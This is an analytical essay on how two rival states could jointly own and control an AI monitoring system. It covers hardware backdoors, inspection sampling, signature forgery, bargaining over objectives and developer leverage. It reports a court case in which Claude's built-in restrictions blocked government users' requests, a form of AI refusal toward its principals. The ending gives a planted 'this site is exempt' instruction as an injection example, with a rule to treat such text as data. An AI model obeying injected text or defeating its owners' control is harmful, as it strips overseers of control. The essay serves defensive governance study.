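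Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms the companies meant. The NSA listed algorithms to look for, and Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from that list that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. Hurst is less sure, because the agency preferred larger curves before these discoveries. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume the problem affects both elliptic curves and RSA, another widely used method.

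This matters for joint control because the best-developed methods of joint signing, including two-party ECDSA and FROST, generally use elliptic curves. So do the attestation signatures of many current chips. If A could forge B's signature, it could approve its own updates, and if it could forge a chip's signature, it could fake an attestation without touching the hardware. A new system should therefore not rely on elliptic curves alone.

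The states should also protect their shares in transit, because an eavesdropper could record B's share now and decrypt it years later, once the connection's encryption can be broken. Using a courier would avoid this risk when the states first store their shares, but the regular deliveries to an enclave would need post-quantum encryption.

The panel that reviewed the November attack recommended combining schemes built on different mathematics, so that one discovery could not break them all. A and B should therefore each sign with both schemes. If A used only one scheme and B only the other, A could approve an update alone by breaking only B's.

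Secrecy about such discoveries could also give one state an advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings promptly to the US government and have not published their methods. If the United States co-owned a system with another country, it might learn that a signature scheme was failing months before its partner did. In the meantime, the partner would keep trusting signatures that the United States might be able to forge.

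*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that being ready to replace an algorithm quickly matters more than trusting any one algorithm. In a joint system, however, the replacement is an update that both states must sign. If the old signature scheme had already failed, A could forge B's approval and install a replacement that suited A. To prevent this, the states would need to put backup public keys, based on different mathematics, into the equipment before it entered service, and keep the matching private keys offline until needed.

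## What if one state builds, hosts or supplies the system?

Suppose states A and B own the data-centre monitor equally. Each has one signature and one share of the key, and either can call a halt. But A's companies designed and made the chips, and the computers are in A and run on its power grid. Although the treaty favours neither state, B's signature protects B only if the equipment A built actually checks it.

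### What A could do with each part

| Part | What A could do | Could B detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Hide a circuit that leaks keys or accepts forged signatures | Not reliably, even with the full design |
| Manufacture | Make a few chips that differ from the agreed design | Only by examining one of those chips |
| Physical hosting | Open a machine and read its keys or weights | Perhaps, with seals, cameras and guards |
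| Electricity | Cut the power, or disturb it briefly so that a chip makes errors | A cut at once, but a disturbance could pass for a fault |
| Software updates | Withhold a repair, or hide a weakness in one | A missing repair easily, a hidden weakness only by close study |
| Spare parts | Delay deliveries until machines fail | Yes, but not whether A meant to delay them |
| Incoming data | Send false readings from its own centres | Only with independent readings to compare |

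B would notice most of the ways A could withhold something, because a power cut stops the monitor and a missing shipment slowly degrades it. B is much less likely to notice something A has added, such as an extra circuit or a false reading, and A would need to add something to redirect the system. Inspectors from B should therefore spend most of their time on design, manufacture and data.

Withholding also matters because A can threaten it. If only A makes the spare parts, it can ask for a higher size limit in its own centres each time B needs a delivery, without damaging a machine or breaking a promise.

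### Cut-offs among allies

In early March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, after Presidents Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled in front of reporters at the White House. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, confirmed the pause on 5 March. The American satellite company Maxar then said that Washington had suspended Ukrainian accounts on a US government service that distributes its images. Sharing resumed on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Ukraine kept its weapons and its legal right to use them throughout. Although it knew about the cut-off at once, it still lacked some of the information it had used to aim those weapons and to decide when to take cover.

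The pause alarmed countries that fly or had ordered the F-35, an American fighter aircraft. Some of their politicians asked whether Washington could disable the aircraft remotely, and the Pentagon office that runs the programme replied that there was no kill switch. That may well be true, but an F-35 needs American software, spare parts from a supply system that the United States manages, and data files that help it recognise enemy radars. Without these, an air force could keep flying for a while, but with fewer usable aircraft and outdated data on enemy radars. Portugal's defence minister publicly questioned how predictable the United States now was, and Canada's government ordered a review of its purchase.

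The monitor would also gradually miss more of what it was meant to find if B could not obtain updates that let it recognise new types of chip. Britain faced a slow cut-off of this kind when the United States ended its support for the Thor missiles.

NATO has since taken on a similar dependence in software. In March 2025 its procurement agency completed the purchase of a version of Maven Smart System, an AI command system made by the American company Palantir. The system combines battlefield data and helps staff plan operations and choose targets. It is used by a headquarters that serves 32 governments, so it is one of the closest things in operation to a joint system. But Palantir is subject to American law. Nobody has reported that Washington has used this as leverage.

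In *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, an article for the British think tank Chatham House, Tinline (2026) argues that using the most advanced American defence technology reduces a country's sovereignty, but that Britain can develop its own without giving up either its autonomy or the alliance. Building a complete alternative to a joint system, though, would defeat much of the purpose of sharing one. It would cost B less to store spare machines, which would keep the monitor running for a time if supplies stopped. If the monitor runs on 100 machines and 5% fail each year, B should expect about 25 failures over five years, and 35 spares would be enough with a probability of about 98%. B would want its own guards where the spares are stored.

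### Hardware that a rival could trust

Neither a stockpile nor a published design protects against hidden additions. Aarne and Petrie describe suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. Anyone could read the standard, but two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could also have arranged to predict its output. The other was the cipher DES, which contained tables of numbers that its designers didn't explain for years. The tables turned out to strengthen the cipher against an attack that wasn't yet publicly known. Nobody had given reasons for the choices in either standard, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they strengthened or weakened it.

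This is why Aarne and Petrie want rival blocs to design the security hardware together and justify each choice. If A's team proposed a constant or layout that the device's purpose did not explain, B's team could reject it. The two teams would settle on choices that neither found suspicious.

Joint design takes time, so Aarne and Petrie expect states to begin with an interim standard based on existing technology. They think rivals most need to work together on the enclosure that should detect drilling and probing, because physical protection is harder to verify than software or the logic of a small security processor. Reviewers can check those after someone else has written them, and open projects such as OpenTitan, a published security chip design, offer a start.

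If the two blocs can't cooperate that closely, they could use two processors instead. Each bloc would design and make its own processor to the same specification, and every output would have to pass through both. If the outputs differed, the device would lock. Suppose bloc A sends the monitor an update with only its own signature. A hidden circuit in A's processor accepts it, B's processor rejects it, and the device locks without installing anything. A would have to corrupt both processors to redirect the system. Other countries could also trust the device if they believed the two blocs were not colluding.

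Paired processors let A lock the device whenever it likes by making its own processor give a wrong answer, which A can then call a fault. B is still better off, because the risk is now that A stops the device rather than secretly redirects it, but it would be better if the device recorded which processor had disagreed. Two processors also break down more often than one, and both will repeat any mistake in the specification.

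Checking that outputs match doesn't protect secrets, either. A's processor could give every correct answer while leaking a key through tiny changes in timing or radio emissions. The same problem would arise if the states ran the whole model twice, on chips from A and on chips from B, and compared the results. Neither state could easily falsify a verdict, but both sets of chips would hold the weights, so each builder could try to steal them. Different chips also round numbers differently, so engineers would have to decide how large a difference in the results to ignore.

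Both states must trust the part that compares the two processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing it inside several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. If A knew a secret way through its own enclosure, it would still have to break B's. The added expense may be bearable. In their illustration, duplication raises the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost.

They also consider a cheaper swap, in which blocs A and B make the enclosures for each other's chips. A then has good reason to build strong enclosures, because it is protecting itself against B. They would not extend the swap to the security processors, because A could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict B's chips.

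### How many chips would inspectors have to test?

A trustworthy design is of little use if the factory doesn't follow it. Aarne and Petrie therefore want representatives of both blocs in the factory, and machinery that can make only the agreed design until an international body unlocks it. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor. Chips would be assigned to laboratories at random, and finished devices to customers at random, so that a state that had corrupted a batch could not choose a friendly laboratory to test it or be sure of buying it.

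As a last layer, inspectors would take a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, attack them, and photograph some of the chips in enough detail to compare them with the design. If they sample a fraction p of the devices and n are compromised, each compromised device escapes with probability 1 − p and all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one is

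1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 0.001 and n at 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

| Compromised devices | Sample 1 in 1,000 | Sample 1 in 100 | Sample 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that the inspectors always recognise a compromised device. If they recognise only 80% of those they test, the chance of catching the batch of 1,000 falls from 63% to 55%.

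Sampling works well against secret training, which would need thousands of compromised chips, but not against the theft of a model. A thief may need only one compromised device, and inspecting one device in 1,000 would miss it 99.9% of the time.

A and B could check the monitor's own computers much more thoroughly, because there would be so few of them. Suppose they need 100 chips. They could buy 200 and take apart 100 chosen at random. If A had altered one chip, the inspectors would have an even chance of finding it. If A had altered two, the chance that both would escape is about a quarter, so A would do best to alter only one. An even chance of exposure might deter A, depending on how much exposure would harm it, but there would also be an even chance that the altered chip goes into service.

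Inspecting new chips does not help if the host's engineers tamper with them later. Aarne and Petrie propose random visits, cameras that show the machines without showing their work, and a log inside each device that records when it was switched off. The host would have to explain every gap. They also expect that both countries' intelligence agencies would keep looking for cheating. A visit that covers few machines is as limited as a factory sample. If inspectors examined one device in 1,000 each month, a single altered device would have about a 94% chance of going undetected for five years. The monitor's owners should examine every machine on every visit.

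### Instruments for a warhead nobody may look at

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. Suppose a host state offers to dismantle a warhead that it says is inside a sealed container. An inspector could check by measuring the container's radiation, but a full measurement would reveal how the weapon is built. The host would suspect an instrument supplied by the inspector of secretly recording the design, and the inspector would suspect one supplied by the host of being rigged to pass a fake.

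The usual answer is an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway began to develop one together in 2007. To build trust in the device, the parties can make several identical sets. The inspector picks some at random to take away and dismantle, and the host uses one of the rest on the warhead. Inspectors probably won't be allowed to take away the set used on the warhead, because its memory may contain secrets.

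Physicists have also tried to keep the secret out of the instrument. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed detectors that the host preloads with secret counts. In a much simplified version, a genuine warhead would add counts of 7, 3 and 9 to three detectors that the host has preloaded with 3, 7 and 1. All three would then read 10, so the inspector would learn that the object matches but nothing about its design. A fake that added 7, 1 and 9 would produce readings of 10, 8 and 10.

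The host could cheat by preloading the detectors to suit a fake warhead. The host must therefore prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors. The inspector then chooses at random which set measures the suspect object and which measures a warhead already accepted as genuine. If the sets differ, the host has an even chance of being caught. After five such rounds, its chance of escaping is 1 in 32. The proposed detectors record neutrons as bubbles in a gel and contain no electronics that could be rigged.

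In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) describe an instrument they built around the 6502, a 1970s processor with only a few thousand transistors. The makers of such chips for home computers are unlikely to have planned a secret switch for warhead inspections decades later, and inspectors can compare an old chip with many others that have survived.

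No treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm that a state dismantled its warheads, so this experience comes from laboratories and exercises. Some of it would still be useful to A and B. A device that checks two signatures and opens or closes a gate can run on small, slow, old hardware, and the inspecting state can choose at random which copy goes into service. The AI model cannot run on old hardware because it needs modern chips with billions of transistors. A one-bit display protects the host's secrets but can leave a dispute unsettled, because an inspector who sees a red light cannot tell whether the warhead is fake or the instrument has failed.

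### What machine-checked proofs add

B can check ordinary software much more thoroughly than hardware. A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, not just the inputs someone tested. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI is well suited to writing such proofs because its mistakes do no harm, since the checker rejects invalid proofs.

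Machine-checkable proofs are valuable between rivals because state B does not have to trust whoever wrote a proof, even if the author is a person, company or AI from state A. B can run the proof through a checker that its own engineers have built.

The main obstacle has been the labor required. The proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel that Aarne and Petrie mention as a possible component, took 20 person-years. Kleppmann expects AI to vastly reduce the work such proofs take, so that engineers can verify much more software.

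A and B could ask for proofs about the programs around the monitor's model, such as the one that checks signatures, but they would have to read carefully what each proof establishes. For example, a proof that a program can never misuse the machine's memory would rule out a common way of breaking in, but the program could still skip every data centre on a list. Before anyone can prove that a program treats the two states alike, someone has to define that requirement precisely, and both states have to agree that the definition matches what they want. Proofs about these programs also would not cover the model's weights, where A may have hidden a preference during training.

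A proof about a program also assumes that the chip carries out its instructions correctly. Engineers can prove things about a chip's logical design as well, but the factory must then have made exactly that design. If the chip contained an extra circuit that activates on receiving a particular number, the proof would no longer guarantee how the machine behaves. A proof about software also cannot stop an engineer from measuring the signals between chips, which is how researchers extracted keys from secure enclaves. Proofs would let B's inspectors spend less time on code and more on hardware.

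### The developer as a third controller

Both states may lack the expertise to build the model. If a company in state A builds it, that company decides what goes into the training data, which requests the model refuses and when the next version is ready. The central question in a 2026 legal dispute in the United States was how much control this gives a developer over a government that uses its model.

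The US defence department wanted Anthropic to relax contract terms that barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

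In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority relied on the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The department had also become unsure that Claude would perform after a disagreement over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation then under way. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

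Anthropic had told the court in April that it could not see, control or shut down its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and that the Pentagon could test them first, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). This is compatible with much of what the majority said about the technology, because a developer that can't reach a model on a classified network may still have shaped, months earlier, what the model will refuse to do. The developer can do so again with each new version. Testing before deployment helps, but testers can't try every request that might come up in a war.

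The judges disagreed about whether motive matters. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade association, explains that the majority looked at what Anthropic does, not why. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read the law as aimed at hostile actors who use deception. CCIA fears that the majority's reading could turn an openly stated contract term into a security risk.

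Both readings have some merit for the owners of a joint system. If the monitor refuses to suspend a dangerous training run, the developer's good intentions do not make B any safer. But if the developer has disclosed a restriction, A and B can test it, negotiate over it or reject it before they sign, which they cannot do with a secret one. The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argues that the court probably will.

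A developer is also subject to the government of the country where it operates. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows how quickly that government can act through the developer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans.

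The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but considered the method too narrow to justify a recall. One of the legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), was a power to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for specific exports. The US government therefore did not have to pass a new law or consult other countries. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) noted that Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan lost access along with everyone else, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with the United States.

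Washington restored access in stages. Late in June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) reported that the episode had by then raised concern about British dependence on American technology. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, described European impatience with Washington deciding which allies may use the models most capable of cyber operations.

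If A's government gave its developer the same order, the joint monitor would not have to stop. Its weights would already be on computers that both states guard, and the developer would have no way to switch it off. But the developer's engineers could no longer send updates to B's officials or discuss faults with them, and B's staff might have to leave the control room because they were foreign nationals. A could do all this without changing a rule, forging a signature or cutting a cable.

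The two states could prepare for this before the monitor started work. They could require the developer to hand over the weights, the training code, a record of the training data and the tools for making updates. Each country would keep a complete set, with the weights encrypted under the split key. Engineers from both countries would practise repairing the monitor without the developer's help. The developer could propose updates but could not sign them. A could also exempt the joint system from its export laws. A's legislature could repeal the exemption later, but it would probably have to do so in public, which would give B some time to find other suppliers.

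## What goal can one system pursue for two states that disagree?

Even if states A and B both trusted the hardware, they would still have to agree on what the data-centre monitor should aim for. Suppose A cares most about catching every forbidden training run, and B cares most about not interrupting legitimate research. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1950s, and since 2017 a few computer scientists have applied their results to AI systems with several owners. Apart from some small simulations, all of this work is theoretical.

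Suppose the monitor has four possible settings, and each state scores them by how much it values the result:

| Setting | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: suspends runs on slight evidence | 10 | 3 |
| Balanced: needs moderate evidence | 8 | 6 |
| Light: needs near-certainty | 4 | 9 |
| Slow: as strict, but with verdicts weeks late | 6 | 3 |

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Three of the four settings are Pareto optimal, but Slow is not, because both states prefer Balanced.

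A setting can be Pareto optimal and still be unacceptable. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that a machine that served one owner and ignored the other would be Pareto optimal, but that two nations would be unlikely to agree to build it.

### Adding up two sets of interests

A weighted sum is a simple way to choose among the settings that pass. The states give each state's interests a weight, multiply each setting's scores by the weights, add the results and pick the setting with the highest total. With weights of 0.5 each, Strict and Light both score 6.5 and Balanced scores 7, so the monitor would use Balanced. It would use Strict if A's weight were above 0.6 and Light if A's weight were below about 0.43. It would not use Slow with any pair of weights.

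The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for this method in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that each person, and the group as a whole, ranks risky options by their expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed that the group respects any preference all its members share. If everyone uses the same probabilities, the group's objective must then be a weighted sum of its members' objectives.

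The theorem leaves the choice of weights open, and choosing them is hard because the two states' scores have no common unit. If A doubled all its scores, it would still rank the settings in the same order, but with equal weights the monitor would now choose Strict. "Equal weights" therefore means little until the states agree how many interrupted research projects are as bad as one missed violation, and each state would argue for the number that suited it.

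### What each state gets if talks fail

The mathematician John Nash found a way to avoid comparing the two scales. The solution that Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived in 1950 starts from each side's fallback, which is what it would get without a deal. For A and B this might be two separate monitors under a treaty. The solution picks the outcome with the highest product of gains:

(A's score − A's fallback) × (B's score − B's fallback).

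If the fallback is worth 2 to each state, Strict gives 8 × 1 = 8, Balanced gives 6 × 4 = 24 and Light gives 2 × 7 = 14. Balanced wins, and it would still win if A doubled its scores, because every product would double. (Nash's theory also allows lotteries between settings, which this example leaves out.)

Now suppose B could build a good monitor of its own, so that its fallback is worth 5. Strict would leave B worse off than no deal. Balanced now gives 6 × 1 = 6 and Light gives 2 × 4 = 8, so the states would choose Light.

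B therefore does better if it has a good alternative, or if A believes B has one. Critch warns that parties bargaining over a shared machine have a reason to exaggerate how good their alternatives are. A could also try to make B's alternative worse, for example by refusing to sell B chips. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations where such threats matter.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, offer a reasonable alternative to Nash's solution. They start from different assumptions and conclude that each side should get the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Whichever formula the states used, the result would reflect how strong each was when they signed. If B's chip industry later caught up with A's, B would have good reason to reopen the deal.

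### When the states expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem requires shared beliefs, but rival governments often disagree about what is likely to happen. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) derives the form of an efficient policy for parties whose beliefs differ.

One example is a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each of them values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to an even split. The robot could not give both of them this result if it kept the same weights on Alice's and Bob's interests after seeing the cake.

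Critch and Russell proved that, in the general case, a Pareto-optimal machine must judge each owner's interests using that owner's own beliefs. It must also multiply each owner's starting weight by the probability that the owner's beliefs assigned to what the machine has since observed.

Suppose A thinks there is a 0.9 probability that companies will start splitting large training runs into small pieces within a year to evade the limit. B puts the probability at 0.1. Their weights start at 0.5 each, and then the splitting occurs:

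1. A's weight is multiplied by 0.9, which gives 0.45.
2. B's weight is multiplied by 0.1, which gives 0.05.
3. Dividing both by their total, 0.5, gives new weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

With these weights the monitor would switch from Balanced to Strict. If no splitting occurred, the weights would be reversed and the monitor would switch to Light. If the scores in the table are the same either way, then before the year begins A expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 from this arrangement, and B expects 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4. Both states expect more than they would get from staying with Balanced, which gives A 8 and B 6.

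Some of this change looks like ordinary learning, since any owner who saw companies splitting runs might want closer checks. But the rule would also make A's interests count nine times as much as B's in every decision, including those unrelated to splitting, such as whose data centres must close for an inspection at a busy time.

The theorem also assumes that each owner knows what the other believes and still does not want to change its own mind. Governments that keep intelligence from each other do not meet this condition. If B had secret evidence about how companies evade limits, A would want to see it before betting. Critch suggests that A might give up some of its weight in return for such information, but leaves the method for future work.

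### Would a state accept losing influence?

A monitor that took readings every day would settle a bet every day, so the effects of even a mild disagreement could add up. Suppose A thinks a certain kind of reading has a 0.6 probability each day, B thinks 0.4, and both stick to these estimates. If the reading appears on 60 of the first 100 days, B's weight falls from 50% to about 0.03%. B would lose much less weight if the beliefs it gave the monitor allowed for learning from experience.

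In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent that follows the rule. The agent acts as though it is in one of two worlds but does not know which. In one world the first owner's beliefs are true and only that owner's goals count, and in the other the same holds for the second owner. As evidence comes in, the agent updates its confidence in each world and uses that confidence as the corresponding owner's weight.

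The agent was tested on a simulated frozen lake, laid out as a grid. One owner, the optimist, believed that every move would succeed and wanted the agent to reach one goal. The other, the pessimist, believed that a fifth of moves would slip and wanted it to reach a different goal. In a world without slipping, the agent first headed for the pessimist's goal. After eight successful moves in a row, which were about six times as likely under the optimist's beliefs as under the pessimist's, it turned towards the optimist's goal.

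In a slippery world, the agent slipped on its first move. The optimist had assigned slipping a probability of zero, so the optimist's weight fell to zero and could never recover. A state that told a joint system it was certain of something would also risk permanently losing all its weight.

Desai and colleagues also estimated the reward that the losing owner, the pessimist, expected at each step. It stayed high until the agent turned away, then fell sharply. They acknowledge that parties in this position "may be tempted to end cooperation", but the simulated owners could not do so. Critch and Russell likewise say that the approach could help negotiators only if the parties still honoured the contract after their bets were settled.

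A conference reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* doubted that people would accept the rule. The reviewer argued that people often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that favours someone else, and that they may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work.

If either state may halt the monitor alone, as earlier sections recommended, the loser of a bet can leave. After A wins the bet about splitting, B gets 3 from the Strict setting, so B would stay if its fallback were worth 2 and leave if it were worth 5. The states could set a minimum for each weight, but if the minimum were high enough to prevent the Strict setting, A would also lose the gain that made the bet attractive.

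Another reviewer hoped that the rule would discourage cheating, because accurate predictions earn influence. The A and B example shows that it can reward a false prediction. Suppose A still believes that splitting has a probability of 0.9 but tells the monitor 0.2:

| | A's weight if it reports 0.9 | A's weight if it reports 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting occurs | 0.90 (Strict) | 0.67 (Strict) |
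| No splitting | 0.10 (Light) | 0.47 (Balanced) |

A still gets Strict if it is right, and now gets Balanced instead of Light if it is wrong. A's expected value by its real beliefs rises from 9.4 to 9.8. B's falls from 8.4 to 5.7, which is less than B would get from Balanced with no bet.

A could also make its prediction come true by splitting a few of its own training runs. With a private copy of the monitor, it could work out beforehand how many to split. Critch accepts that the theory is a poor fit for machines that someone might copy or simulate, because the theory treats the machine as separate from the world it acts on.

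### Two paymasters

A and B might each try to influence the system separately instead of agreeing on one objective. Economists call this common agency. Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency* (1986) analyses a model in which several principals independently offer rewards to one agent. The principals can all see the results but not what the agent did to produce them. An example is a firm that pays taxes to several levels of government, each of which wants it to behave differently.

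The combined rewards induce the agent's action at the lowest possible cost, whatever that action is, but it usually differs from what the principals would have chosen together. When results depend on the agent's effort, the agent often makes too little effort. Suppose extra care by the monitor's repair crew would be worth 8 to the two states together and would require 6 in bonuses. A state deciding alone whether to raise the bonuses would pay the full 6 but receive only half the benefit, 4, so it leaves them as they are.

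This loss disappears in a few special cases, including when the agent has no preference between its actions. A monitor without preferences might fit that case, but the engineers who train and repair it would not, because they have careers and prefer some tasks to others.

Bernheim and Whinston's remedy is for the principals to make their offers to an intermediary, which alone rewards the agent. The principals must not deal with the agent directly, because one who did could cancel out what the others had offered.

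A and B should therefore have one joint office pay the monitor's engineers and rate its answers during training, rather than each doing so separately. The Military Committee in Korea similarly turns the wishes of two governments into a single set of instructions for their shared commander.

Economists are still developing these models. *Decomposing Common Agency* (2026) deals mainly with principals who each care only about their own dealings with the agent, then extends the analysis to principals who also care about each other's dealings with it. A and B would need the extended analysis, because each cares a great deal about what the monitor does in the other's country.

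### Why a state might misstate what it wants

So far the states have told the monitor what they value. AI developers often have a system infer people's goals from their behaviour instead. An assistance game is a mathematical model of this process, in which a machine tries to help a person without knowing at first what the person wants. The person has every reason to teach it well, because both have the same aim.

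Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that when a machine serves several people instead of one, it pursues some combination of their goals while each person still pursues their own. A person may therefore gain by misleading it.

Suppose the monitor studies how sure each state's officials want to be before they suspend a run, and uses the average. A would suspend at 40% certainty and B at 60%, so honest behaviour gives an average of 50%. But if B's officials act as though they need 80%, the average rises to 60%, which is what B wants. A can respond by acting as though it would suspend runs on no evidence (0%), and B can then move to 100%. The average is back at 50%, but the monitor hasn't learned what level of certainty either state really wants. If A had really wanted to suspend at 10%, both states would have ended up at the same extremes,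 and the average would still have been 50% instead of the honest 35%.

Fickinger and colleagues simulated a machine that learned from the routes two people took on a grid of 30 squares. The second person did best by being honest when the two wanted similar things, but by taking a misleading route when they wanted different things. In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a computer can find misleading routes quickly, so the states could not count on manipulation being too hard to work out.

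Combining preferences in a better way would not fully solve the problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that, when people may have almost any preferences, a decision rule gives them no reason to act strategically only if it limits the choice to two outcomes, lets one person choose, or picks at random between rules of those kinds. Charging each party for the harm its choices do to the others can remove the reason to act strategically in some settings, but Fickinger and colleagues leave payments out.

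One proposal is to make people worse off if they mislead the machine. In a vote among three options by three people, a third of possible preferences are open to manipulation if voters simply announce a choice. The share drops to a ninth if voters also have to live with the option they name, and care about that as much as about the final result. In the grid simulation, however, honesty was the best strategy only when the person cared more than 100 times as much about the route itself as about what the machine did afterwards.

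A and B could try this by having each state apply its preferred standard to its own data centres for a year, after which the monitor would learn from what each had done. If A pretended to want suspensions even without evidence, it would disrupt its own research. B would lose much less by exaggerating how lax a standard it wanted, because its companies could carry on working. The method also shows only how each state treats its own centres, and A might want different rules for B's.

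### A shared aim or a list of permitted actions?

The states could give the monitor a broad aim, such as preventing dangerous AI development in both countries while hindering research as little as possible. Or they could allow it only a short list of actions, such as reading the meters at named sites, alerting both governments when a run exceeds the size limit, and suspending that run for 72 hours.

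A broad aim would help the monitor handle things its owners had not foreseen. If companies started splitting their runs, it could look for the pieces without new instructions, while a monitor working from a list might miss them until both governments approved a change. A broad aim also allows trades, such as closer checks on one kind of site in return for fewer on another. Critch and Russell studied shared objectives mainly because nations unable to agree on one might build separate systems and race each other, with less time to make them safe.

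Before A and B could write a broad aim, they would have to settle how much each state's interests count, which beliefs to use and what each would get without a deal. Both would have reasons to misstate all three. A list of actions requires much less of them, because they can consider one action at a time and vote on whether to add it. Each vote has only two outcomes, so neither state gains by voting against its real preference, provided that the vote affects nothing else. In practice they would probably trade votes, and whoever drafted the proposals would have some influence over the result.

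A list is also much easier to check, because either state can look up whether the monitor was allowed to suspend a run. Under a broad aim, a small bias could pass for judgement. Suppose A had trained the monitor to favour it in 55% of close calls. After 100 close calls, B might count 55 in A's favour, but a fair monitor would have about an 18% chance of favouring A at least that often. B would need to see roughly 600 close calls to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias, if it accepted a 5% risk of accusing A when the monitor was fair.

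A list of rules can still be unfair, since a monitor might inspect only one state's sites without breaking a rule. The states would have to add a rule for choosing sites, such as picking them at random, with each state's chance of selection proportional to its computing power.

The list is the better starting point for rivals because they can verify it without trusting each other's stated goals. They could still get some of the benefit of a broad aim by letting the monitor propose additions, which would take effect only if both governments approved. Close allies could give the monitor more discretion. Their interests overlap more, so each has less to gain from misleading it and less to lose from a decision that favors the other.

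## Can a model be trained to refuse orders from only one owner?

With a list of permitted actions, A and B don't have to agree on a goal. But officials will still send the monitor instructions, and A may send one that B would not have approved. Developers can train a model to decline such an instruction, much as they already train commercial models to decline some customers' requests. This training may stop a careless official, but it protects B much less against a government that helped build the model.

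### How developers rank the people a model serves

A commercial model takes instructions from the company that made it, the business that builds a product on it and the person using the product. Developers rank these parties to settle conflicts among them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a published description of how its models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority. Fixed "root" rules rank highest, followed by OpenAI's other instructions, the business customer's, the user's and, last, guidelines that anyone can override. Text from a web page or a tool has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it some.

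The rule about outside text would suit the monitor. If a meter report from one of A's centres contained the words "this site is exempt", the model should treat them as data, not an order.

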